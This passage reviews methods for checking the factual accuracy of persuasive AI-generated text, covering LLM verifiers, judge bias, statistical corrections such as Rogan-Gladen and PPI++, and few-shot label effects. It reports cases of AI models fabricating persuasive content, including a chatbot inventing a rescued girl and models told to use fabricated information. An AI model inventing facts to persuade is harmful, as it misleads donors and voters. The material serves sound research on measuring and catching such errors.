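H is the number of exact attributes the listing mentions, and h(x) is 1 if the listing gives attribute x correctly and 0 otherwise. S is the number of loose attributes mentioned, and s(x) is a mark from 0 to 10 for how well the listing matches the database on attribute x. A listing that gives the price, bedrooms and bathrooms correctly but gets the living area wrong has an exact score of 3 / 4, or 0.75. If its address is marked 10 and its home insights 6, its loose score is (1.0 + 0.6) / 2, or 0.80.

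For the exact attributes, GPT-4o mainly extracts information. It fills in a form with whether the listing mentions each attribute and what value it gives, and the value either matches the database or does not. The loose attributes require more judgment. GPT-4o first extracts them, then uses a second prompt to score the match, with 0 for completely incorrect, 5 for partially correct and 10 for perfect. The scoring is lenient, because an address counts as a good match if only part of it, such as the city and state, is correct. A listing could therefore give the wrong street in Chicago and still score well.

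The AI-written listings scored as mostly faithful on both measures. The human-written ones did worse on the exact attributes, which Wu and colleagues traced to vague wording. One agent gave a house's living space as "nearly 2,000 (1,828) sqft". The check counts this as an error because 2,000 is 9% too high, even though the true figure follows in brackets. The same sentence would have passed if the extractor had copied 1,828 into the form instead of 2,000.

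Wu and colleagues call it debatable whether this is really a hallucination, although some buyers complained about such language. On the five-grade scale for liberties it would probably be a 2, since the reader gets the exact figure immediately. The lower human scores are therefore weak evidence that estate agents invent facts. They more likely reflect agents rounding figures and a yes-or-no check marking the rounded figures as false.

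A model that Wu and colleagues had trained on human-written listings also scored lower. They suggest that the untrained model tends to copy figures from its prompt and that training on human-written listings stopped this. A charity that trains a model on its most successful letters could likewise teach it to depart from the facts it is given.

Three graduate students then repeated the checks. They ranked the systems in much the same order as GPT-4o on the exact attributes but in a different order on the loose ones. They also agreed with one another less about the loose attributes, with a kappa of 0.58 against 0.74 for the exact ones. The question is therefore part of the problem, since "roughly right" means different things to different people. Copying out a bathroom count and comparing it with a database leaves little room for interpretation.

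This check has a large gap, because it starts from the record and asks whether the listing matches it. FActScore starts from the text and asks whether each claim has support. A false claim about something that the record doesn't cover gets past the first method. One of the AI-written listings promises "strong investment potential", which none of the four exact attributes can confirm or refute. Another places a flat "among the top 2% for amenities in Chicago". The evidence for that is a ranking of many listings, which the generator had in its prompt but which is not among the six attributes in the check. (The buyer who read it called it nonsense.)

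A check that started from the record would test the malaria letter's claims about the villages, the percentage and the price. It would miss the claim about thousands of children, because the record has no entry for deaths. A charity could use a form to check the figures in its record and an extractor to find the letter's other claims.

### Replacing a claim instead of deleting it

Deleting a failed claim corrects the text but often removes what made it persuasive. Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, describe a chatbot that asked people to donate to Save the Children and invented a girl called Maria whom it said the charity had rescued from poverty. Deleting Maria would make the message accurate but leave it without a story.

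Their own system, PersuaBot, tries to keep the purpose of the passage while changing its content. A language model drafts a reply and splits it into sections by purpose, such as telling a story about the charity's impact. The system breaks each section into claims, searches a collection of documents for evidence and labels every claim. If a section fails, the model writes a search query based on the section's purpose. For Maria's section, the model searches for inspiring stories of children the charity has helped, since a search for Maria herself would find nothing. It finds two real sisters, Maha and Maya, who were injured by a landmine in Yemen, and rewrites the whole reply around them. If the search finds nothing suitable, PersuaBot drops the section.

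In the malaria letter, the invented claim is meant to show that the nets do some good. A search of the record for evidence of benefit would find the 14% fall in cases, which could replace the invented claim.

Furumai and colleagues had 160 crowdworkers role-play a conversation about donating with one of four chatbots, including PersuaBot (40 people per chatbot). Evidence supported 94.3% of PersuaBot's claims, compared with 76.1% for plain GPT-3.5, the model it is built on. Users rated PersuaBot 3.9 out of 5 for persuasiveness, against 3.5 for GPT-3.5. With so few users per chatbot and such widely spread ratings, that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that accuracy made the chatbot less persuasive.

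Another chatbot in the comparison removes unsupported claims without looking for substitutes. In the same test, evidence supported 88.8% of that chatbot's claims, and its persuasiveness rating was 3.1. In simulated conversations about travel to Japan, with a language model playing a reluctant customer, evidence supported 66.8% of its claims when it used Meta's Llama 3, compared with 80.5% for Llama 3 alone and 90.0% for PersuaBot. Furumai and colleagues found that the chatbot still tried to be persuasive after removing claims and made up more to replace them. PersuaBot had the highest share of supported claims in nine of the twelve simulated settings, tied in one and came slightly behind this chatbot in two.

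PersuaBot took its evidence from Save the Children's own website, and the people who labelled the claims relied on the same documents. "Supported" therefore means only that the charity makes the same claim. When the chatbot states that 85% of the charity's spending goes to programmes, the check confirms that the charity reports this figure, not that the figure is accurate.

The final rewrite can also introduce new errors. In the test with real people, about 6% of PersuaBot's claims still lacked support after checking and replacing. A developer who copies this design should run the verifier again on the finished text.

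### Political arguments and the open web

Political arguments rarely come with a table of facts, so the verifier has to find its own evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which 19 language models tried to change participants' minds on 707 political issues. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from 668,823 of the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to its sources. At one call per message and one per claim, the checking would have required more than 1.1 million model calls.

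The average score was 77. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that threshold. They had two professional fact-checkers repeat part of the work. Accuracy varied widely between prompts. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the same change in prompt, the accuracy of GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

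GPT-4o also made more claims per conversation when told to use information, more than 25 compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. At those rates of accuracy, a typical conversation would contain about nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two. A verifier that reports only the share of accurate claims, which fell by a fifth, would badly understate this more than fourfold increase in inaccurate claims.

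The prompt that asked for information was also the most persuasive of the eight that Hackenburg and colleagues tried. One possible explanation is that a model persuades by making many claims and gets more of them wrong as it looks for more to say. They found more support for this than for the idea that false claims persuade better than true ones because a made-up statistic can always be chosen to fit the argument.

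The researchers tested whether inaccurate claims make a model more persuasive by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt, but its estimated persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. They also compared all the experimental conditions. After adjusting for the total number of claims, they found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive in any of the three experiments.

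The first test is weaker than it sounds, because an extra 2.5 points of inaccuracy would be unlikely to have a visible effect either way. The second compares averages across conditions that differed in many other respects. Still, both support the same conclusion, and so does a third result. Training two open models on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness about the same. If falsehood is mostly a by-product, a verifier can remove false claims without making a campaign much less persuasive, and campaigns would have less reason to resist checking.

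When calculating each model's accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues also left out conversations that contained no checkable claims. A message that persuades through flattery or fear alone therefore doesn't affect the average, however manipulative it is. The corrected malaria letter would raise the average even though it is misleading.

### A gap between political sides

The side a model argues for can affect its accuracy as much as its prompt does. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. A search-enabled Perplexity model scored the accuracy of the messages. In the United States, messages in favour of Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower on average than messages in favour of Kamala Harris. In the standard version of the other two experiments,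 messages for the candidate on the right also scored lower, by about 3 points in Canada and 6 in Poland.

A regression by Lin and colleagues implies that the American gap shrank from about 35 points in the first reply to about 9 in the fourth, mostly because the pro-Trump messages improved. Lin and colleagues also gave 12 other models the prompts from 400 of the original conversations and collected a first reply from each. All 12 were less accurate when they argued for Trump, by an average of 49 points.

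A low score could come from an inaccurate generator or a biased verifier. To test for bias, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of the verifier's assessments to about 800 people, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. For each assessment, the crowd agreed with the verifier on average. This makes a large political bias less likely, although the raters saw the verifier's opinion before giving their own.

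Lin and colleagues scored whole messages rather than individual claims, and some of the verifier's explanations show the drawbacks. One pro-Trump message, about trust and his legal troubles, got 90 out of 100. The explanation identifies no false statement. It describes the analysis as balanced and suggests more precise information about the legal issues and a fuller view of his economic record. The message therefore seems to have lost ten points for incompleteness, although the scale was supposed to measure accuracy. Judging each claim separately would have made such a deduction less likely, because there would have been no false claim to mark down.

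A campaign or regulator that measures accuracy on one side's messages therefore can't assume that the result holds for the other side. It needs to test messages from both sides and measure accuracy separately for each.

### What counts as accurate

By the summer of 2026, a newer model looked far more accurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies, mainly to test whether a warning about the chatbot's purpose would make it less persuasive. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, made 12,681 checkable claims, and 95.7% of them scored above 50. People who saw no warning still moved 12.6 points towards its position on a 100-point scale, so it didn't need many false claims to be persuasive.

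The 95.7% figure depends on the cutoff, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report enough of the score distribution to show how much. Of the 545 claims that failed, 284 scored exactly 50, 12 scored between 21 and 49, and 249 scored 20 or less, nearly all of them zero. 70.0% of all claims scored 90 or more.

| Rule for an accurate claim | Share accurate | Claims that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20 | 98.0% | 249 |
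| 50 or more | 97.9% | 261 |
| Above 50 (the rule in the study) | 95.7% | 545 |
| 90 or more | 70.0% | about 3,800 |

Any passing score from 21 to 50 gives nearly the same number of failures. Compared with requiring a score above 50, accepting 50 or more cuts the number of failures by more than half, while requiring 90 multiplies it by seven. Depending on the cutoff, one could truthfully report that 2% or 30% of the chatbot's claims failed the check.

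The scores of exactly 50 are ambiguous. The verifier may have rated those claims half true, or it may have found no evidence and given them the middle score. An editor would cut or correct a half-truth but look for a source for an unconfirmed claim. A separate verdict for missing evidence would have distinguished the two cases.

The quarter of claims that scored between 51 and 89 matter more for persuasive text. Describing 14% as "nearly a fifth" could easily score in that range, since it gets the direction right but overstates the size. Accepting every claim that scores above 50 may be reasonable for a study of outright misinformation, but a charity that wants to catch exaggerations would need a higher cutoff.

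About 1 claim in 23 failed, but the failure rate is higher when counted by conversation. The extractor found at least one claim in 1,448 conversations, and in 367 of these (25%), at least one claim did not score above 50. A campaign that applied the worst-claim rule would have had to stop or correct a quarter of these conversations, including those where the verifier was wrong or unsure.

### Why 81% and 95.7% are not comparable

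The rise from 81% accuracy in the 2025 study to 95.7% in the 2026 study doesn't show that persuasive models became more accurate, because the studies differed in almost everything except how they checked claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same procedure as Hackenburg and colleagues, in which GPT-4o extracted the claims and the search-enabled GPT-4o scored them, with the same prompts and the same cutoff. They set the extractor to its least random setting because the earlier study had not specified one.

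The 81% figure covers 19 models, some of them small and weak, and eight styles of persuasion, while the 95.7% figure covers one recent model and one style, the prompt that asks for facts and evidence. The closest earlier figures are for strong models given that prompt, which were 62% for GPT-4o and, in separate experiments, 56% and 72% for GPT-4.5. Compared with these figures, the improvement would be much larger than 15 points. But GPT-4.5's two results differ by 16 points with the same kind of prompt, so a change of experiment alone can change the figure substantially.

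The topics also differed. From a pool of 688 policies, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in the earlier study. Accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 99.3% across policies, so another selection could have changed the average. If persuasive arguments are easier to find where evidence is plentiful, this selection would also have favoured accurate claims, but neither study tested that.

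The evidence had changed too. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their checks in April and May 2025, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran theirs on 1 August 2026. A search in 2026 can find reports published since 2025 and miss pages that have disappeared. A statistic that was correct when a model learned it may be out of date when the verifier looks it up. An unchanged verifier can therefore score the same claim differently on different days.

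The newer chatbot also made 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the earlier average of 0.70. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may be able to supply more information without the loss of accuracy found in 2025, but they do not treat their result as a controlled comparison. A controlled comparison would require running the old and new models on the same policies with the same prompt, then checking both sets of claims on the same day.

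## Treating verifier scores as measurements to be corrected with human labels

The accuracy figures of 81% and 95.7% for political arguments come from one verifier's uncorrected verdicts. Some statisticians would treat these figures as imperfect measurements. They would measure the verifier's error rates on texts that people have labelled and use those rates to correct the figures, without changing the verifier itself.

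A better prompt can reduce a verifier's errors, but it can't guarantee a correct total. The share of texts that a verifier flags has two parts, the faults it catches and its false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × fault rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − fault rate)

The charity's verifier had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 on 200 labelled letters. At those rates, it would flag 6.3% of letters if 2% were faulty, about three times too many, but only 37.5% if half were faulty. The flagged rate equals the true rate only when about 14% of letters are faulty, because missed faults and false alarms then cancel out. A developer could adjust the prompt until the two rates match on the test set, but they would differ again as soon as the share of faulty letters changed. Only a verifier that makes no mistakes gets the total right at every fault rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge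 Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites several studies in which judges still made errors after developers had optimised their prompts or trained them on human labels.

### The correction formula

Solving that equation for the fault rate gives the correction:

fault rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the share of texts that the verifier would flag if every text were acceptable. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.65 for this verifier. Dividing by it restores the differences that the verifier's errors have shrunk.

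| Letters flagged | Calculation | Estimated share faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.65 | 1.5% |
| 12% | (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.65 | 10.8% |
| 20% | (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.65 | 23.1% |

The flagged rate doubles between the first row and the second, while the estimated fault rate rises sevenfold. When the verifier flags 6% of letters, nearly all the flags are false alarms. If it flagged only 4%, the formula would give a fault rate of −1.5%, which is impossible. A negative estimate means that one of the figures is off by chance, or that the verifier's specificity is now higher than it was on the labelled letters.

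### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Suppose the verifier flags 12% of 5,000 letters. The estimate of 10.8% inherits the uncertainty in three measured numbers: the flagged rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that counts all three. Without its small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin of error is

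1.96 × √(A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

- A = flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate) / number of texts checked
- B = (1 − fault rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of acceptable texts labelled
- C = (fault rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of faulty texts labelled

| Term | Based on | Value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 letters checked | 0.000021 | 7% |
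| B | 160 acceptable letters labelled | 0.000236 | 74% |
| C | 40 faulty letters labelled | 0.000061 | 19% |

The margin is 5.4 percentage points, so the true fault rate is probably between about 5% and 16%. With the small-sample adjustments, the interval is almost the same, 4.7% to 16.0%.

The 200 labelled letters account for 93% of the variance. If the verifier checked a million letters instead of 5,000, the margin would shrink only from 5.4 points to 5.2. Labelling four times as many letters would cut the margin to 2.9 points. A charity that ignored the labelled set and treated the raw 12% as an ordinary survey result would report a margin of 0.9 points, which is far too narrow.

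Specificity matters most here because most letters are acceptable, so a small change in the false alarm rate adds or removes many flags. The estimate would be 13.4% if the true specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.95, and 7.9% if it were 0.93. When faults are rare, uncertainty about specificity can make the estimate uninformative. If 6% of letters were flagged, the interval would run from 0% to about 7%, and the charity could not tell whether it had a problem.

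Lee and colleagues tested their interval in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 accuracy levels. Each evaluation used 1,000 texts and 200 labels. Their interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval based on the raw count almost never did, except at a few levels where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

### Which texts to label

The margin also depends on how the charity divides its labels between faulty and acceptable letters. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, using them for a rough estimate of the error rates, and then choosing the rest according to a rule. For a fairly accurate verifier, the rule in terms of faults is

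faulty labelled / acceptable labelled ≈ flagged rate / (1 − flagged rate) × √((1 − sensitivity) / (1 − specificity))

For the charity, this is 0.136 × 2.45, or about 0.33, which means 50 faulty letters and 150 acceptable ones. This split gives the same margin as the original 40 and 160, while an equal split would widen it to 6.2 points.

Faulty examples are hard to collect because an expert has to read each letter to find out whether it is faulty. The charity could plant errors in good letters instead, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones its generator makes. The measured sensitivity would then be too high and the corrected fault rate too low.

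The experts could also skip the verifier, label a random 200 of the 5,000 letters and report the share they find faulty. At a fault rate of 10.8%, the margin of error would be 4.3 points, narrower than the formula's 5.4. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a verifier must be to give a better estimate than human labels alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 when half the texts are faulty, and at least about 0.92 when 11% are. They tested seven current models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers.

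The formula's main advantage is that the charity can reuse its labels. It could measure the verifier once, then correct the scores for next month's letters without asking an expert to read any of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied one set of labels on this scale.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The researchers measured its sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 labelled pairs and used them to correct totals drawn from 65,704 pairs. Because pairs from the same paper tend to resemble each other, the researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole papers. A charity whose 5,000 letters come from ten campaigns should likewise resample whole campaigns. The correction assumes the same error rates for all 65,704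 pairs, which the researchers name as a limitation.

### When the error rates change

Lee and colleagues argue that the formula still works when new data differ from the labelled data. In their simulation, half of the new answers were correct, while the share of correct answers in the labelled data varied from 25% to 75%. Of the corrections they tested, only this formula remained unbiased throughout. But the simulated judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets of data, so the result covers changes in how common faults are but not in what they look like. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could change the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

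Switching to a new generator could easily change the verifier's error rates and make the correction wrong. Suppose the charity switches models and the verifier again flags 12% of letters. If the new model's faults are subtler and sensitivity has dropped to 0.50, the true fault rate is 15.6%. If instead its livelier style causes more false alarms and specificity has dropped to 0.90, the true rate is 3.3%. The charity would report 10.8% in both cases if it still used the old error rates.

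Fiedler found a worse case in real data, where Mistral Large graded biology exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, little better than guessing. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval from 19 to 49, which excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false precision, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

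Measuring J for each generator would have revealed the problem in biology, but it would not have been enough in mathematics. There, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Checking J also requires labels for each generator, which undoes much of the reduction in labeling work from sharing them.

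A change of topic can do similar damage. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had judges state the probability that an answer was correct, then applied corrections from one type of task to another, such as from mathematics to summarising. One method assumed, as Lee and colleagues do, that only the share of correct answers had changed. It helped on data the researchers had constructed to fit that assumption, but on real changes of task it made the probabilities worse on average, and in 49% of 448 cases. The method had only 16 unlabelled scores from each new task, so noise may explain part of the failure.

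Fitting a correction to labels from the new task worked better than reusing one from another task. A reused two-parameter correction made the probabilities worse in 34% of cases, compared with 12% for one fitted to 16 labels from the new task. For a one-parameter correction, the figures were 13% and 9%. Most of the judges were small open models, and the one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a similar pattern. For the charity, this suggests labelling at least a few new letters whenever it changes its generator or its cause.

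### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, starts from fresh labels. People label a random sample of the texts in question, and the verifier grades all of them. The gap between the two in the sample corrects the verifier's total:

fault rate = flagged rate in the other texts + (human fault rate − flagged rate) in the sample

Suppose experts label 200 of the 5,000 letters and find 22 faulty (11%), while the verifier flags 26 of the same 200 (13%). It flags 12% of the other 4,800. The verifier's rate was 2 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 2 points from 12% gives an estimated fault rate of 10%. The charity doesn't need to know the verifier's sensitivity or specificity, or why it errs.

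A refined version, called PPI++, decides how much weight to give the verifier:

fault rate = human fault rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the other texts − flagged rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 removes the verifier's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the simple version. The best value for the charity's verifier is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 11% + 0.57 × (12% − 13%), or 10.4%. This is a little below the experts' 11% because the verifier flagged a slightly larger share of letters in the sample than elsewhere, a hint that the sample contained more faulty letters than usual.

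| Method | The 200 labelled letters | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 40 faulty, 160 acceptable | 5.4 points |
| Human labels alone | Random sample | 4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, simple | Random sample | 3.9 points |
| PPI++ | Random sample | 3.4 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the simple version is always more precise than the correction formula unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ is the most precise of the three. They also compared the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, with labels for a tenth of the votes. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the formula, which is most of the range from 0% to 100%.

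This precision depends on drawing the labelled texts at random from the texts being measured. The charity can't use labels from last year's letters, or label only the letters that an editor found suspicious. Fiedler shows that if it reuses labels from another generator anyway, λ has to be 1 divided by J to remove the bias, which turns PPI++ into the correction formula. For the charity's verifier, λ would be 1.54. For Mistral Large on Gemma's biology answers, it would be nearly 11, which would magnify every small mismatch between the two generators. Even with fresh labels, PPI++ gave a poor estimate with such a weak judge. It correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, but by 14.9 points, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) missed the true lead of 4.8.

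Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all texts))

Here ρ is the correlation between the verifier's verdicts and the human labels. For the charity, ρ² is about 0.38, so 200 labels combined with the verifier's verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 317 labels alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and finds that a judge below 0.2 is not worth using. He also recommends at least 30 random labels for each generator under comparison. As with any test set, developers should not use the labelled texts to adjust the prompt.

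Scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because, when a judge makes little random error, even a slight, consistent preference for one group of texts looks statistically significant.

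He also constructed an example in which a judge favoured long answers and a new prompt made answers shorter but better. The true improvement was 1.5 points out of 25. The judge's raw scores showed no difference, although its agreement with human labels was 0.83. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate was an improvement of 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32). Correcting for a particular bias, such as a preference for length, would have required someone to suspect that bias first.

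### Correcting graded scores

Many verifiers give grades instead of a yes or no. Lee and colleagues extend the formula to grades by measuring how often the verifier gives each grade to texts that people put in each category. For the five-grade scale for liberties, the charity would have to estimate 20 error rates, and 200 labels would leave very few examples of the rarer grades. Merging grades would help. Chen and colleagues instead estimate the average human score for each grade the verifier gives, which takes only five averages.

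A third option is to fit a line or curve from the verifier's scores to human ones. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared two ways of doing this on a 1-to-5 scale. The first, a Bayesian linear correction, fits a straight line and starts from the mild assumption that the judge is roughly right. With 100 labels, the line was 1.10 + 0.86 × score, so a 3 became 3.68. The second used a small neural network that can fit a curve.

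| Correction | Labels | Error in the average | Typical error per text | Mismatch in the spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.031 |
| Flexible | 100 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.058 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.037 |
| Flexible | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.026 |

Morandi concludes that the linear correction is better with about 100 labels and the flexible one with 1,000 or more. The evidence for preferring the linear correction at 100 labels is thin. Even with that few, the flexible method had the smaller typical error, and the linear one was clearly better only at matching the overall spread of scores. When he repeated the linear correction 50 times with new random data, its average mismatch was 0.060, no better than the flexible method's result from a single run. The linear method is still easier to fit and check, which is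 a fair reason to start with it.

The result for 1,500 labels follows partly from how Morandi set up the experiment. He generated the judge's scores with an equation that included a curve no straight line can fit, and his "human" scores came from GPT-4. The experiment shows that extra labels don't help a straight-line fit when the true relationship is curved, but it can't show how curved that relationship is for real verifiers and people.

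### A correct total and a wrong verdict

Every correction in the table brought the average score within 0.08 points of the true average, but the typical error on a single text remained above 0.3. Morandi gives the extreme example of a corrector that assigns the average human score to every text, which makes its average exactly right but leaves it unable to distinguish the best text from the worst.

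The same thing happens with the charity's 5,000 letters. The verifier flags 600, and the formula estimates that 538 are faulty. If the error rates are right, the letters divide roughly like this:

| | Faulty | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 377 | 223 | 600 |
| Passed | 161 | 4,239 | 4,400 |
| Total | 538 | 4,462 | 5,000 |

The charity can use the total of 538 to decide whether to change its generator or hire another editor, but not to identify individual faulty letters. On average, a flagged letter has a 63% chance of being faulty, and the correction doesn't show which 223 of the flagged letters are false alarms. It also doesn't change the verifier's verdict on any letter in the mailing, including the malaria letter.

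Recalibrating each score doesn't necessarily improve decisions either. When Afrin and Shihab applied a correction fitted on other tasks and kept the pass mark at 0.5, the share of answers that passed fell from 74% to 37%, and the expected loss from the decisions rose from 0.51 to 0.73 on their scale. The correction had lowered many scores without changing the ranking of the answers. A charity that recalibrates its verifier therefore has to choose its pass mark again.

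An editor would have to read all 600 flagged letters to remove the 223 false alarms. The 161 faulty letters that the verifier missed are harder to find, since they are only about 1 in 27 of the 4,400 that passed. The charity would have to read all 4,400 or use a verifier that misses fewer.

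## What labelled examples in the prompt do to the scores

If the charity wants its verifier to miss fewer faulty letters, the easiest thing to try is adding a few labelled examples to the prompt. These might teach the verifier how the experts distinguish colour from exaggeration. But they may only lower or raise every letter's score, and the charity could get the same effect by moving the pass mark.

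Suppose a verifier scores four letters from 0 to 100 and passes anything above 50. If it learns from the labelled examples in its prompt, the order of the scores changes. Examples that only raise or lower every score by the same amount may change how many letters pass, but they keep the letters in the same order.

| Letter | Experts | No examples | After a push | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
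| Plain and accurate | Accept | 62 | 77 | 70 |
| Vivid but accurate | Accept | 44 | 59 | 64 |
| Stretched figure | Reject | 51 | 66 | 38 |
| Invented claim | Reject | 28 | 43 | 15 |

Without examples, the verifier passes the letter with the stretched figure and rejects the vivid but accurate one. If the examples only push every score up by 15 points, the letter with the stretched figure still scores higher than the vivid one, so no pass mark can separate good letters from bad. If the verifier learns the difference from the examples, any pass mark between 38 and 64 works. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show which happened, because a push also raises accuracy if the verifier was too harsh or too lenient to begin with.

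### How a model with fixed weights uses examples

Examples in a prompt affect the verdict only because the model reads them before it writes. They do not change its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and it keeps nothing for the next call. From a series of letters and verdicts, a model can infer what separates a pass from a fail, and also that "pass" is the usual verdict.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) starts from three older papers on this problem. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that GPT-3 leaned towards whichever label was most common among its examples. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that the mix of labels mattered more than whether they were correct. If wrong labels work nearly as well as right ones, the model can't be learning much of a standard from them. *Fantastically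 Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022) found that changing only the order of the examples could change accuracy by up to 30 points. These three papers tested models that are now several generations old.

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a remedy, contextual calibration. The developer keeps the examples in the prompt but replaces the text to be judged with something empty, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. Suppose the verifier gives the empty text 0.8 for "pass" and 0.2 for "fail". The developer divides the probabilities for every real letter by these figures and rescales them to sum to 1. A letter with 0.7 for "pass" and 0.3 for "fail" then has 0.37 and 0.63, so its verdict changes from pass to fail.

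This calibration can undo a shift in the scores, but like other kinds of rescaling, it does not change the ranking. It is also harder to use in fact-checking, because an empty letter contains no errors, so a verifier that passes it may be right. Ahmad and colleagues recommend this kind of calibration for judges but did not test it.

### When most of the examples are acceptable

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether a judge's verdicts follow the balance of labels in its examples. One model answered questions about short videos. A second, the small Llama 3.1 8B, compared each written answer with a reference answer and accepted or rejected it, without seeing the video. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge's four examples. Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

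| Dataset | Accept examples, out of 4 | Judge accepts | People accept | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 2 | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| NExT-QA | 2 | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| NExT-QA | 3 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 |
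| MSVD-QA | 3 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

With mostly-accept examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. The mostly-reject examples were equally unbalanced but didn't produce a comparable drop in the acceptance rate. On NExT-QA, people rejected 87 of the 200 answers. The judge rejected 54 of those 87 when given mostly-reject examples (a sensitivity of 0.62), but only 21 when given mostly-accept examples (0.24).

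With balanced examples, the judge accepted roughly the right number of answers, but its verdicts on individual answers still often differed from the human consensus. Its kappa with that consensus was between 0.17 and 0.36 across all the example sets, while the two people had a kappa of about 0.69 with each other. With mostly-accept examples, kappa was 0.195 and 0.209 on the two datasets. On NExT-QA, the error counts imply a kappa of 0.17 for one balanced set, slightly worse than with mostly-accept examples, and 0.30 for the other. With 200 answers, that gap could be chance.

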